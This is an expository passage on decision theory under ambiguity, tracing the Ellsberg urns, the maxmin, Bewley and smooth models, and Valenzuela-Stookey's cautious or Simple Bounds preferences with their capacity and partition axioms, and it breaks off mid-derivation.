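# Cautious Preferences as a Model of Ambiguity Aversion

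## Ambiguity aversion and the models built to describe it

Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer a bet with known odds over an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, subjective expected utility, cannot explain it. Under that theory a person attaches a probability to every event and treats a guess of one half the same as the known one half of a fair coin. Theorists have proposed many alternatives since the 1980s. *Subjective complexity under uncertainty* (Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, 2023) introduces a recent one, cautious preferences, which attributes the aversion to a limit on how complicated a prospect a person can evaluate. The older models explain it in other ways, and they all start from the same puzzle about two urns.

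### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asked his readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The number of red balls in Urn I is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 100. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. The typical respondent did not care which colour to bet on within either urn, but most people preferred a bet on Urn II to the same bet on Urn I, whether the colour was red or black.

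Suppose that such a person did hold a probability q that a ball from Urn I is red. Then:

Preferring Urn II for red means 1/2 > q.

Preferring Urn II for black means 1/2 > 1 − q, so q > 1/2.

No number satisfies both lines. Her attitude to risk cannot explain her choices, since all four bets have the same two prizes. Nor can a focus on the worst outcome, which is zero dollars for every bet. The small minority who prefer Urn I for both colours face the same contradiction, with the inequalities reversed.

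The economist Frank Knight, whose 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty Ellsberg was reviving, had imagined nearly the same comparison. He concluded that the ignorant bettor would have to act as if the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not. Many kept to their choices after he pointed out that they conflicted with the theory, and he reported that Leonard Savage, who had built the theory, was among them. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the ambiguity of a person's information, "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". People became somewhat less reluctant to bet on Urn I after seeing a balanced sample of two or four balls from it, but they would still pay much less to bet on it than on Urn II.

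Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning. Laboratory work since then has mostly supported his findings. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) lists studies that found ambiguity aversion among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students.

### Acts, mixtures and the Independence axiom

Most of the models that followed use a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In this framework, a state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. For Urn I, the uncertain fact is the number of red balls, k, so there are 101 states. An act is a prospect, described by the outcome it gives in each state. That outcome may itself be a lottery, a gamble with stated odds such as a spin of a roulette wheel. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state.

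If the utility of 100 dollars is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of a lottery over these two prizes is its chance of winning. Betting on red from Urn I is the act r, which gives a k/100 chance of winning in state k. Betting on black from Urn I is the act b, which gives a chance of 1 − k/100. A bet on Urn II is a constant act, c, because it gives a one-half chance in every state.

The mixture αf + (1 − α)g of two acts f and g gives, in each state, f's outcome with probability α and g's outcome with probability 1 − α. In state k, the even mixture of r and b wins with probability ½ · k/100 + ½ · (1 − k/100) = ½. This probability is the same for every k, so the mixture is equal to c.

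A certainty equivalent of an act is a constant act that the decision maker finds equally good. In the urn problem, one can write it as a chance of winning. If she is indifferent between r and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of 100 dollars, the certainty equivalent of r is 0.4.

Subjective expected utility values an act by

V(f) = Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where p is her prior, the single probability she holds over the states, and u is her utility for lotteries. Under any prior, r is worth the average proportion of red balls, and b is worth one minus that average. The two values always add up to 1, so they cannot both fall short of the ½ that c is worth, and this is the contradiction of the two urns again.

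The axiom that forces this result is Independence. Write f ≿ g for "f is at least as good as g". Take any acts f, g and h and any α strictly between 0 and 1. Under Independence, the ranking

αf + (1 − α)h ≿ αg + (1 − α)h

holds whenever f ≿ g holds, and fails whenever f ≿ g fails.

Independence requires that mixing two acts f and g with the same third act h, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the decision maker prefers. The usual defence treats the mixture as a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, she gets h whatever she chose, and if it lands the other way, she faces the original choice between f and g, which she should settle as she did before. A preference satisfies Independence and four milder conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, respect for state-by-state dominance, and at least one strict preference) exactly when it can be represented by expected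 utility.

Most people's preferences in Ellsberg's example violate Independence. They are indifferent between r and b, so under Independence, mixing each bet equally with b would leave them indifferent between ½r + ½b and b. But ½r + ½b is c, the bet on the known urn, which they strictly prefer to b. Any theory in this framework that describes their preferences must give up either Independence or the assumption that they can rank r and b.

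### Three valuations of the unknown urn

Maxmin expected utility gives up part of Independence. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1989; Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replace the single prior with a closed and convex set C of priors and value an act by the lowest expected utility it has under any of them:

V(f) = min { Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) : p in C }.

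Suppose C contains every prior under which the average proportion of red balls lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet on red is then worth 0.4. The bet on black is also worth 0.4, because its minimum is reached at a different prior, one under which the average proportion of red balls is 0.6. Either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5, which gives Ellsberg's pattern. The same pattern holds for any set with average proportions on both sides of one half. If C contains every prior on the 101 states, both bets on Urn I are worth zero, and she would swap either of them for any lottery with a positive chance of winning.

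Truman Bewley kept Independence and let go of completeness. On his unanimity ranking, f is at least as good as g only if every prior in the set agrees:

f ≿ g if and only if Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p in C.

With the same C as before, r beats every lottery with a chance of winning of 0.4 or less and loses to every lottery with a chance of 0.6 or more. She does not rank r against lotteries between those two numbers, including a bet on Urn II at 0.5, so r has no certainty equivalent. Nor is she indifferent between r and b, since some priors favour one and some the other, so the one-step argument against Independence does not apply. The ranking by itself therefore does not always predict what she chooses. Bewley added an assumption of inertia: she keeps whatever she already has unless something else is better under every prior. Given a ticket for Urn I, she would keep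 it rather than trade for a ticket on Urn II, and the reverse if she began with Urn II. This differs considerably from what Ellsberg's respondents reported.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, also uses many priors but gives each of them a weight. The weights M form a second-order prior, a probability over probabilities. An increasing function φ then transforms each expected utility before the averaging:

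V(f) = Σₚ M(p) · φ( Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ).

If φ is linear, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, like a square root, variation in expected utility across the priors lowers the value of the act. Suppose φ(x) = √x, each prior assigns probability 1 to one composition of Urn I, and all 101 compositions have equal weight. If k is the number of red balls, the value of the bet on red is the average of √(k/100), about 0.665, while the value of the bet on Urn II is √0.5, about 0.707. Squaring 0.665 gives a certainty equivalent of about 0.44 for the bet on red, and black has the same value by symmetry. An expected utility maximiser with the same weights would value each of these bets at exactly 0.5.

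### Hedging and Uncertainty Aversion

Maxmin expected utility and the smooth model with a concave φ have a property in common, and Gilboa and Schmeidler made it an axiom. Uncertainty Aversion requires that an even mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either:

if f ~ g, then ½f + ½g ≿ f,

where f ~ g means that she is indifferent between them. The intuition is hedging. The bet on red does well in exactly those states where the bet on black does badly, so mixing them cancels the dependence on k. Under maxmin with the set above, r and b are each worth 0.4 and their even mixture is worth 0.5. An expected utility maximiser would gain nothing from the mixture, and Independence would make her indifferent to it.

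Gilboa and Schmeidler's other main axiom is certainty-independence, which requires Independence only when the third act h is constant. Mixing an act with a fixed lottery scales the act's variation across states without offsetting any of it, so the mixture offers no hedge. These two axioms, together with the milder conditions that expected utility also needs, characterise maxmin expected utility.

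One of the earliest objections to Ellsberg also relied on hedging. Anyone who dislikes Urn I can flip a fair coin, bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails, and so have an even chance of the prize whatever the urn contains. Howard Raiffa made a similar argument in 1961 about Ellsberg's companion problem, which uses a single urn with three colours. Coin flips between the bets reduce to the same even chance, so he saw no basis for a strict preference between the flips. K. R. W. Brewer replied two years later that this works only for a person who is free to bet on an event or on its complement. Ellsberg had already noted that a free choice might change the answers, and his questions never let the respondent choose both colour and urn. The hedging objection also treats a coin flip that settles the colour before the draw as equivalent to a mixture inside each state. Anscombe and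 Aumann assume this equivalence, but a person may well not accept it.

### What a set of priors measures

In a maxmin model, a person may have a wide set C because she knows little about the urn, and also because she dislikes not knowing and so gives weight to compositions she thinks rather unlikely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation of the Ellsberg choices includes both elements: the subject has too little information to form a single prior and, being averse to uncertainty, she considers the lowest expected utility over the priors in her set. They prove that a person's choices determine the set uniquely, but one cannot tell from those choices how much of its width comes from ignorance and how much from dislike of it.

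The α-maxmin rule gives weight α to the lowest expected utility over the set of priors C and weight 1 − α to the highest. Although α seems to measure pessimism and C ignorance, the rule does not reliably separate the two. Suppose a person allows every possible prior on Urn I and sets α = 0.6. Her value for a bet on red is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4, and her value for black is the same. The maxmin decision maker with average proportions between 0.4 and 0.6 also values both at 0.4, and the two agree on every bet on the colour of one ball from Urn I, whatever the prizes. Yet the first knows nothing about the urn and is moderately pessimistic, while the second has fairly firm views and assumes the worst within them. Machina and Siniscalchi report a parallel case for the three-colour urn, where a weight of 2/3 on the minimum with the widest set gives the same preferences as a weight of 1 with a narrower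 one.

In the smooth model, M is meant to hold the beliefs and φ the attitude, but the two are not in general identified from ordinary choices alone. Suppose one person is sure that Urn I is all red or all black, with even odds, and has the only slightly curved φ(x) = x^0.85. Another considers all 101 compositions equally likely and has φ(x) = √x. Both value a bet on either colour at about 0.44. Observing bets on the composition itself would help, and in a laboratory the experimenter can settle them by opening the urn, but outside the laboratory such bets are often hard to find.

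Thibault Gajdos, Takashi Hayashi, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud took another approach in 2008, making the information part of what people choose between. In their model, the decision maker ranks pairs, each made up of an act and a stated set of possible probabilities. How much of the stated set she takes seriously reflects her attitude to ambiguity. The approach requires a set of probabilities that somebody can state to her.

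Under cautious preferences, by contrast, the decision maker holds one prior and applies it without distortion to any act that takes few enough distinct values for her to grasp. The bet on red from Urn I has 101 possible values, which may well be too many. She values an act too complicated for her only as highly as the best simple act that is never better than it. The number of values she can handle is meant to capture her understanding, and valuing more complicated acts from below is meant to capture her attitude. Valenzuela-Stookey counts this explicit separation among the model's useful features. The drawback is that cautious preferences do not in general satisfy Uncertainty Aversion, since a mixture can be harder to grasp than the acts that went into it.

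A 2020 working paper, "Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty", includes an application of the model to wage contracts. Valenzuela-Stookey published a later version in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2023. This version omits the application and presents a more general class of preferences before the original model. Theorem 4 characterises cautious preferences in both versions, but some earlier results are numbered differently.

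## Which prospects a person understands

A cautious person treats the acts she understands differently from the ones she does not, so the model has to distinguish them. Valenzuela-Stookey does this using the person's choices, counting an act as well understood if the person has a certainty equivalent for it.

### Why a certainty equivalent

A certainty equivalent is a constant act, and constant acts are a natural way to measure how well a person understands a prospect. In the 2020 working paper, Valenzuela-Stookey argues that they are the easiest acts to compare with any other, apart from acts that are better or worse in every state. The more constant acts a person can rank against an act, the better she understands it. Someone who fully understands the bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn might say that it is worth exactly a 43 percent chance of the prize. Someone who partly understands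 it might say that it is better than a 30 percent chance and worse than a 60 percent chance, but be unable to rank it against the chances in between.

A person with continuous preferences can fail this test only if her preferences are incomplete. Suppose she can rank every pair of acts. Take any act, and consider lotteries that give its best outcome with probability λ and its worst outcome otherwise. At λ = 1 the lottery is at least as good as the act, and at λ = 0 the act is at least as good as the lottery. If her ranking never jumps as λ changes, then at some λ each is at least as good as the other, and that lottery is a certainty equivalent. If an act has a certainty equivalent, she can rank the act against every lottery, so a single lottery that she cannot rank against it is enough to show that she does not understand the act.

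The test applies to one act at a time, even when she has to choose between two. Let k again be the number of red balls in the unknown urn. Suppose one act has a different value for each of the ranges 0–33, 34–66 and 67–100, and another has a different value for each remainder when k is divided by three. To compare them state by state, she would have to keep track of nine combinations. But if she has a certainty equivalent for each act, she can rank the equivalents, so by transitivity she must also rank the acts. Valenzuela-Stookey considers an alternative in which she can compare two acts only if their combined division of the states is small enough. He acknowledges its appeal but rejects it because it violates transitivity. Evidence on lotteries gives some support to the alternative. Enke and Shubatt, in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, found that the most important component of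 their complexity indices was how dissimilar the lotteries on offer were, which is a property of the whole set.

### The Basic Conditions

The model begins with six fairly standard requirements on the ranking, which Valenzuela-Stookey groups together as the Basic Conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preorder | Every act is at least as good as itself, and the ranking is transitive. | If the bet on red beats a 30 percent chance, it also beats a 20 percent chance. |
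| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. | A bet on red for 100 dollars is at least as good as the same bet for 90 dollars. |
| Archimedean Continuity | The ranking of mixtures does not jump at a limit. | If mixtures of f and g are at least as good as h whenever f's share is below one half, the even mixture is too. |
| Nontriviality | She strictly prefers some act to some other. | She prefers 100 dollars to nothing. |
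| C-Completeness | She can rank any two constant acts. | She can rank a 43 percent chance against a 42 percent chance. |
| Double C-Independence | Mixing an act and a constant act with a further constant act, in equal proportion, preserves their ranking. | If the bet on red is at least as good as a 40 percent chance, an even mixture of that bet with the sure prize is at least as good as a 70 percent chance. |

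Monotonicity rules out a common kind of confusion, in which someone misreads an insurance contract and so strictly prefers a plan that costs more whatever happens. The decision maker in the model knows what every act gives in every state and has difficulty only in turning that knowledge into a value.

Mixing an act with a constant act shrinks the gaps between its values and shifts them all up or down. Under Double C-Independence, a person who understands the resulting act also understands the original. For example, if she understands a bet that pays 49 or 51 units of utility, she also understands one that pays 0 or 100 on the same events.

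### From partitions to a capacity

An act's partition divides the states into cells within which the act gives the same utility. If an act gives a concert ticket in one state and 50 dollars in another, and the person likes the two equally, both states belong to the same cell. Monotonicity already makes her indifferent between acts that match in utility state by state, so distinguishing between equally good outcomes could not affect her choices.

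Partitional Complexity requires that if a person understands an act, she also understands every act whose partition is the same or coarser. Suppose she can price an act that pays 10, 20 or 50 dollars depending on which of the three ranges k falls in. She must then be able to price an act that pays 10 dollars if there are at most 66 red balls and 50 dollars if there are more, because it merges two of the ranges. She must also be able to price any other act on the same three ranges, whatever the prizes.

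Axiom C0 requires a person to understand every act that takes only two values. For any event, such as "the number of red balls is prime", she must be able to find a lottery she considers exactly as good as receiving 100 dollars if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

These two axioms still allow her understanding to be patchy. She might understand every act on ten consecutive ranges of k but no three-valued act that depends on whether k is odd. Valenzuela-Stookey's Theorem 1 covers this general case, in which the well-understood acts correspond to some collection of partitions that contains every coarsening of its members. Two more axioms restrict the collection.

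Axiom C1 concerns a person who understands an act and considers two cells of its partition possible. If those cells are combined and the result is split in two another way, she must also understand acts on the new partition. Valenzuela-Stookey describes this as robustness to local changes, but a local change can be drastic. For example, someone who understands acts on the ranges 0–33, 34–66 and 67 or more, and considers the first two possible, must also understand acts on the cells "odd, up to 66", "even, up to 66" and "67 or more".

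Axiom C2 deals with null events, on which changing an act's prize never makes her strictly prefer one version to the other. If she is certain that the urn holds at least one red ball, then k = 0 is null. C2 requires her to be indifferent between an act she understands and the same act with a different prize at k = 0, so an extra value in a state she has ruled out cannot confuse her.

Theorem 2 follows. If a person satisfies the Basic Conditions, Partitional Complexity, C0, C1 and C2, there is an N, either a whole number of at least 2 or infinity, such that

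she understands an act if and only if its partition has at most N non-null cells.

This N is her capacity, and it comes from her choices, not from the modeller. For any given number of non-null cells, she understands either all partitions with that many or none of them, so if she can evaluate one act with four values but not another, her preferences violate the theorem's assumptions.

### Changing two cells at a time

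C1 allows only two cells to change, whereas the theorem covers all partitions of a given size, however much they differ. A lemma connects the two by showing that any two partitions with N cells are linked by a finite chain of N-cell partitions in which each step leaves N − 2 cells unchanged.

With six states, a chain can go from the partition 12 | 34 | 56 to the target 14 | 25 | 36 in two steps. The target cell 14 has one state in each of the first two cells, so the first step pools those cells and splits them into 14 and 23, giving 14 | 23 | 56. The second step pools 23 and 56 and splits them into 25 and 36.

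Sometimes the proof needs an intermediate step. Suppose the goal is to get from 1234 | 5 | 6 to 12 | 34 | 56. Joining 5 and 6 alone would leave only two cells, so the proof starts with the cell 1234, which is a union of target cells. It splits off 12 and merges 34 with 5, giving 12 | 345 | 6. It then pools 345 and 6 and splits them into 34 and 56.

The chain always ends, even with infinitely many states, because two partitions with N cells each cut the states into at most N² pieces. Once two pieces of the same target cell are together, the procedure never separates them.

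The theorem now follows. If she understands one act with M non-null cells, applying C1 along the chain shows that she understands every partition with M cells, and Partitional Complexity extends this to every partition with fewer cells. C0 guarantees that she understands partitions with two cells. Her capacity N is the largest M for which she understands partitions with M cells, or infinite if there is no largest M.

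### Why Independence has to give way

Expected utility also needs an independence axiom, but the usual one is too strong here, as the bet on red shows. That bet is an equal mixture of 100 simpler bets, where bet j pays the prize if the urn holds at least j red balls. If the urn holds k red balls, exactly k of the simpler bets pay, so the mixture wins with probability k/100, just as the bet on red does.

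Each of the 100 bets has two values, so by C0 she has a certainty equivalent for each. Under full Independence she could replace each bet in the mixture with its certainty equivalent, one at a time, and stay indifferent at each step. She would end with a constant act as good as the bet on red. One can build any act with finitely many values from two-valued acts and constants in this way, so she would understand all of them, and N would be infinite.

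Valenzuela-Stookey therefore uses S-Independence, which restricts Independence to cases where the person understands all five acts: f, g, h and the two mixtures.

Suppose a person has capacity 2, and f is a bet that pays 1 if k is at least 50 and 0 otherwise. Mixing f evenly with a bet that pays 1 if k is below 50 gives a constant act, so S-Independence can apply. But mixing f evenly with a bet h that pays 1 if k is even gives an act with three values (0, ½ and 1), so S-Independence does not apply.

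*Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024) gives an example in which mixing also makes an act simpler. In the model, a person values an act at its expected utility minus a penalty that depends on the act's partition. Three states are equally likely. A risky plan pays 1, 3 and 4 in the three states, and a safe plan always pays 2. An investor may choose the safe plan because the risky one is too much trouble to think about. Mixing each plan evenly with an act that pays 3, 1 and 0 turns the risky plan into a constant payoff of 2 and the safe plan into one that pays 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The investor now prefers the mixture containing the risky plan, which is simpler and has the higher average, so her ranking has reversed if she chose the safe plan before.

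### One probability from many bets

S-Independence and the earlier axioms together imply that she evaluates the acts she understands by expected utility, with a single probability P. If winning a bet has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the probability of an event A is the utility of her certainty equivalent for a bet on A. This number is the same whichever larger partition A belongs to, because the bet is the same act.

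What needs proof is that these numbers add up. With a capacity of 3 or more this is straightforward, because for two events A and B that cannot both happen, she understands acts on the partition into A, B and everything else. With a capacity of 2 she understands no act that separates all three. Valenzuela-Stookey's proof gets round this with a hedge. Suppose there are three states. One act loses 1 unit of utility in state 1 and gains 1 unit otherwise, so it is worth 1 − 2P(1). Another loses 1 unit in state 3 and gains 1 unit otherwise, and is worth 1 − 2P(3). Their even mixture gives 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3, which is a bet on state 2. S-Independence then gives

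P(2) = ½(1 − 2P(1)) + ½(1 − 2P(3)) = 1 − P(1) − P(3).

If she values a bet on state 1 at 0.2 and a bet on state 3 at 0.5, she must value a bet on state 2 at exactly 0.3. A person with capacity 2 therefore has an ordinary probability over all events, although she can put an exact value only on acts with two values. She brackets other acts between simpler ones, which is a separate part of the model.

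### Learning from a sample

Valenzuela-Stookey offers a statistical account of why merging cells should make an act easier to understand. A person has K independent draws of the state from a distribution she does not know, and she estimates an act's value by its average over the draws. The draws may be real data, or they may represent contemplation, in which she consults her beliefs a little at a time. She gauges her error with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples of size K from the original draws, with replacement, and observing how much the average varies.

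For example, an act pays 0, 80 and 60 units of utility in three states with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. Its expected value is 50 and its standard deviation is 30. If a person estimates the expected value from 16 draws, the standard error of her estimate is 30/√16 = 7.5. Merging the first two states and paying their average, 40, in both leaves the expected value at 50 but reduces the standard deviation to 10 and the standard error to 2.5. Her estimate is less noisy because she no longer has to learn how often the first state occurs relative to the second.

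Valenzuela-Stookey proves in general that replacing an act's values on two cells with their conditional mean gives an error distribution that every risk-averse judge would prefer. The same holds for the bootstrap estimate when the sample mean is used instead of the true mean.

To link noise to understanding, he needs a rule for when she will rank an act against a sure amount c. In his main example, she ranks the act above c if the average of φ over her bootstrap estimates is at least φ(c) − k, where φ is increasing and strictly concave and the constant k > 0 is her tolerance for noise. She ranks c above the act if c is at least her estimate. Suppose φ is the square root, k is 0.01 and the 16 draws happen to match the true probabilities. Noise lowers the average of φ for the original act by about 0.02, which exceeds her tolerance. She ranks the act above sure amounts up to about 49.85 and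 below those of 50 or more, but does not rank it against amounts in between. For the merged act the reduction is only about 0.002, which is within her tolerance, so the act has a certainty equivalent of 50.

The noise result concerns only one act on the merged partition, the one that pays the conditional mean. It therefore supports only weak axioms, which Valenzuela-Stookey sets out in an appendix. The first is that, for every event, the decision maker understands some bet on it. The second is that, if she understands an act, then for every coarser partition she understands some act with that partition. He adds a condition on mixtures. For example, if she understands acts that pay (10, 20, 50) and (10, 10, 50) on the same three cells, she also understands their mixtures, such as (10, 15, 50). Given the Basic Conditions, these axioms imply Partitional Complexity.

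He concedes that nobody can test "there exists" axioms. To refute the claim that a person understands some bet on an event, one would have to try every possible pair of prizes. This does not affect Theorem 2, because one can state it with Partitional Complexity and C0 to C2, and a single counterexample would refute any of those. But it weakens the suggestion that the role of partitions follows from something more basic, because the more basic axioms depend on the learning account for their appeal.

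That account also conflicts with other parts of the model. Take a bet that pays 0 or 100 at even odds. With 16 draws, eight of each, its standard error is 12.5 and noise lowers its value by about 0.06, so the person in the example cannot price it, although it has only two values. She can price a bet that pays 40 or 60, whose standard error is 2.5. But the second bet is a mixture of the first with a sure 50, and Double C-Independence requires her to understand both or neither. On every partition, some acts have values so close together that their noise falls within her tolerance. Together with the Basic Conditions, this means she would have to understand every act, which makes N infinite. Sampling noise is a good reason to think that coarser partitions are easier, but under this rule it does not produce a finite capacity.

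### Whether counting values is too crude

In the sampling example, the difficulty of an act depends on how many values it has and how far apart they are. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) bases its measure of complexity on the distance between values. It compares three lotteries. One gives even chances of losing or gaining 100 dollars. Another has a hundred equally likely payoffs, evenly spaced from minus 50 cents to plus 50 cents. The last gives even chances of losing or gaining one cent. Counting outcomes makes the hundred-payoff lottery by far the most complex and treats the other two as equally complex. This seems wrong, since a person could reasonably round the hundred payoffs to zero.

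Principi measures complexity as the average distance between a lottery's outcomes and the single outcome that best summarises it. If distance is measured in dollars, the three lotteries score 100, about 0.25 and 0.01. His theory concerns lotteries with known odds, but the objection also applies to acts. A person with capacity 3 has no certainty equivalent for an act with four nearly equal values, but she has an exact one for a two-valued act with enormous stakes.

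Part of the answer is that failing the test need not matter much. Valenzuela-Stookey points out that if an act is very close to one the decision maker understands, the simple acts just above and below it determine its value almost exactly, so her choices change smoothly even though an act either passes the test or fails it. This addresses the case of the hundred small payoffs but not the case of large stakes, because under C0 a two-valued act is never hard to understand, however large its stakes.

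The other complaint about counting is that it treats all partitions of the same size alike, whether they divide numbers into ranges or into odd and even. Gu and Chan avoid this by requiring only that a finer partition have at least as high a cost as a coarser one, so two partitions with three cells each can have different costs. But adding a tiny share of another act can split a cell and raise the cost abruptly, so they require continuity only for mixtures that leave the partition unchanged. Valenzuela-Stookey's more general version, without C1 and C2, also lets partitions of the same size differ, and it avoids these abrupt changes. He gives up that generality mainly for tractability, and cites experiments in which people undervalue lotteries with more outcomes.

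### Events that are hard to judge in themselves

C0 is probably the most contestable axiom. Valenzuela-Stookey defends it on the grounds that "complexity is a property of comparisons between acts" and not of events. But people seem to find some events hard to judge, even when the bet on them is very simple.

Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, define unambiguous events by a person's preferences between bets. Their main example is Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or green in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green", so adding a prize for green reverses their ranking of red and blue. Epstein and Zhang treat such a reversal as the mark of ambiguity. Roughly, an event is unambiguous if changing the prize on it never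 alters which of two other events a person would rather bet on, and the same is true of its complement. In this urn, red and "blue or green" are unambiguous, while blue and green are each ambiguous.

Their theory assigns probabilities only to unambiguous events, and two unambiguous events can overlap in an ambiguous one. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, and a person knows only that red and blue together make up 50 and that green and blue together make up 50. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" are then unambiguous, but "blue" is ambiguous.

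None of this can arise under C0, because every event has an exact probability. If the states are the colours drawn, someone who prefers betting on red to betting on blue must also prefer betting on "red or green" to betting on "blue or green", so the model can allow for Ellsberg's choices only if the states are the possible compositions of the urn. Even then, C0 requires her to put an exact price on a bet that the urn holds more than 20 blue balls, though she may know nothing about how many it holds. Her ignorance can affect her choices only through acts with many values. The model does not fit someone who cannot price that bet, whatever her capacity.

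Dropping C0 would require another way to sort the events, which has proved difficult to find. In response to Epstein and Zhang's article, *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?* shows that well-behaved preferences can produce the Ellsberg pattern even on events that Epstein and Zhang's definition classes as unambiguous. It conjectures that the problem comes from any attempt to identify beliefs from choices alone when there is ambiguity, rather than from their particular definition. C0 avoids the problem by assuming that no event is hard to judge.

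## Bounding a complicated prospect with simple ones

A person with capacity 2 can put an exact value on a bet that the unknown urn holds at least 50 red balls, or on any other bet that either pays or doesn't. She has no certainty equivalent for the bet on drawing a red ball, which has 101 possible values, but she can bound it with two acts that have only two values each. The first gives a 50 percent chance of the prize if there are at least 50 red balls and nothing otherwise, so it is never better than the bet on red. The second gives a 50 percent chance if there are at most 50 red balls and the prize for certain if there are more, so it is never worse. If she thinks all 101 compositions equally likely, the first act is worth ½ · 51/101, or about 0.252, and the second is worth about 0.748. Valenzuela-Stookey builds the rest of the model on comparisons of this kind.

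### Two bounds and an axiom

A simple lower bound of an act f is a best N-simple act that is no better than f in any state, where N is the person's capacity. A simple upper bound is a worst N-simple act that is no worse than f in any state. Several acts can tie. In the urn, for example, a lower bound that starts paying at 51 red balls is worth as much as one that starts at 50. She is indifferent between tied acts, so L(f) can denote the expected utility of any simple lower bound under her prior P, and U(f) that of any simple upper bound.

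Here, "nowhere" means nowhere except on null events. If she is certain that the urn holds at least one red ball, a terrible prize at k = 0 does not reduce the lower bound. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that this exception matters only when an act's most extreme payoffs are separated from the rest and occur only on a null event. Otherwise, one can choose bounds that hold in every state.

Write f ≥ g when f is at least as good as g in every state. Uniform Comparability requires that if f ≿ g, and f does not dominate g in this way, then there are well-understood acts h and k such that

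f ≥ h ≿ k ≥ g.

The converse needs no new axiom, because if such acts exist, Monotonicity gives f ≿ h and k ≿ g, and transitivity then gives f ≿ g. Under Uniform Comparability, a person has no other way to rank a complicated act against one it does not dominate. Valenzuela-Stookey adopts this axiom because he wants to assume as little as possible about how people extrapolate from the acts they understand.

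### The Simple Bounds representation

Theorem 3 states that a preference satisfies the Basic Conditions, Partitional Complexity, C0, C1, C2, S-Independence and Uniform Comparability exactly when there are a capacity N, a prior P and a utility function u such that

f ≿ g if and only if f ≥ g or L(f) ≥ U(g).

Choices determine N and P uniquely, and they determine u up to its zero point and unit. Valenzuela-Stookey calls these Simple Bounds preferences.

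The most useful h is the best well-understood act below f, which gives the simple lower bound L(f). The most useful k is the worst well-understood act above g, which gives the simple upper bound U(g). Suitable h and k therefore exist exactly when L(f) ≥ U(g).

One still has to show that a best simple act below f exists, because ever better simple acts might approach a value s without reaching it. She would then rank f above every constant act worth less than s, but not above one worth exactly s, since no simple act below f is worth that much. This jump in her ranking at s would violate Archimedean Continuity. Valenzuela-Stookey also proves, without using the axioms, that the bounds exist for every capacity, prior and bounded payoff function, so a modeller can choose all three freely. His more general version allows well-understood partitions of different sizes. It has the same formula, but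 its definition requires the bounds to exist.

Without the condition f ≥ g, a complicated act would not be as good as itself, because its lower bound is worth less than its upper bound.

### An act that pays the state

Suppose the state ω is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the act f yields utility ω, so its expected utility is ½. A person with capacity 2 can bound f from below with an act that yields 0 when ω is below some cut-off t and t otherwise. This act has expected utility t(1 − t), which is greatest at t = ½, so L(f) = ¼. She can bound f from above with an act that yields t up to the cut-off and 1 beyond it. That act has expected utility t² + (1 − t), which is smallest at t = ½, so U(f) = ¾.

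With capacity N, she can divide the states into N intervals. On an interval of width d, the lower bound equals the act at the left end and falls short of it by d at the right end. The average shortfall is d/2, so the interval costs her d²/2 in expected utility. The widths add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all 1/N. The total cost is then N · (1/N)²/2 = 1/(2N), and the same reasoning applies from above:

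L(f) = ½ − 1/(2N) = (N − 1)/(2N)

U(f) = ½ + 1/(2N) = (N + 1)/(2N)

| Capacity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

A constant act c is its own lower and upper bound, so she ranks f above c if c is at most L(f), and below c if c is at least U(f). She cannot rank f against any constant strictly between L(f) and U(f). With capacity 2, these constants include 0.3 and 0.7, although her prior gives f an expected utility of ½.

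Theorem 3 covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, and f has a continuum of them. But the bet on red from the urn is a finite version of f, and its bounds of 0.252 and 0.748 are close to ¼ and ¾.

The bounds can also rank two complicated acts. An act g that pays 0.3(1 − ω) is better than f when ω is small. With capacity 2, U(g) is 0.3 · ¾ = 0.225, which is below L(f) = 0.25, so she prefers f. If g pays 0.4(1 − ω) instead, U(g) rises to 0.3 and she can no longer rank the two, even though f has expected utility 0.5 and g has 0.2. With capacity 3 and the same g, L(f) is 0.333 and U(g) is 0.267, so she prefers f again.

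### Finding the cut-offs

When an act depends on the state in an irregular way, the number of possible partitions is enormous, but almost all of them are irrelevant. Suppose a candidate for the lower bound pays 30 in a state where f pays 35, and 20 in a state where f pays 50. Raising the 20 to 30 keeps the candidate below f, adds no new value and makes it at least as good. So one need only consider candidates that never pay less where f pays more, and their cells hold states whose payoffs are neighbours when sorted by size. On each cell, the highest constant that stays below f is the cell's lowest payoff. The problem becomes

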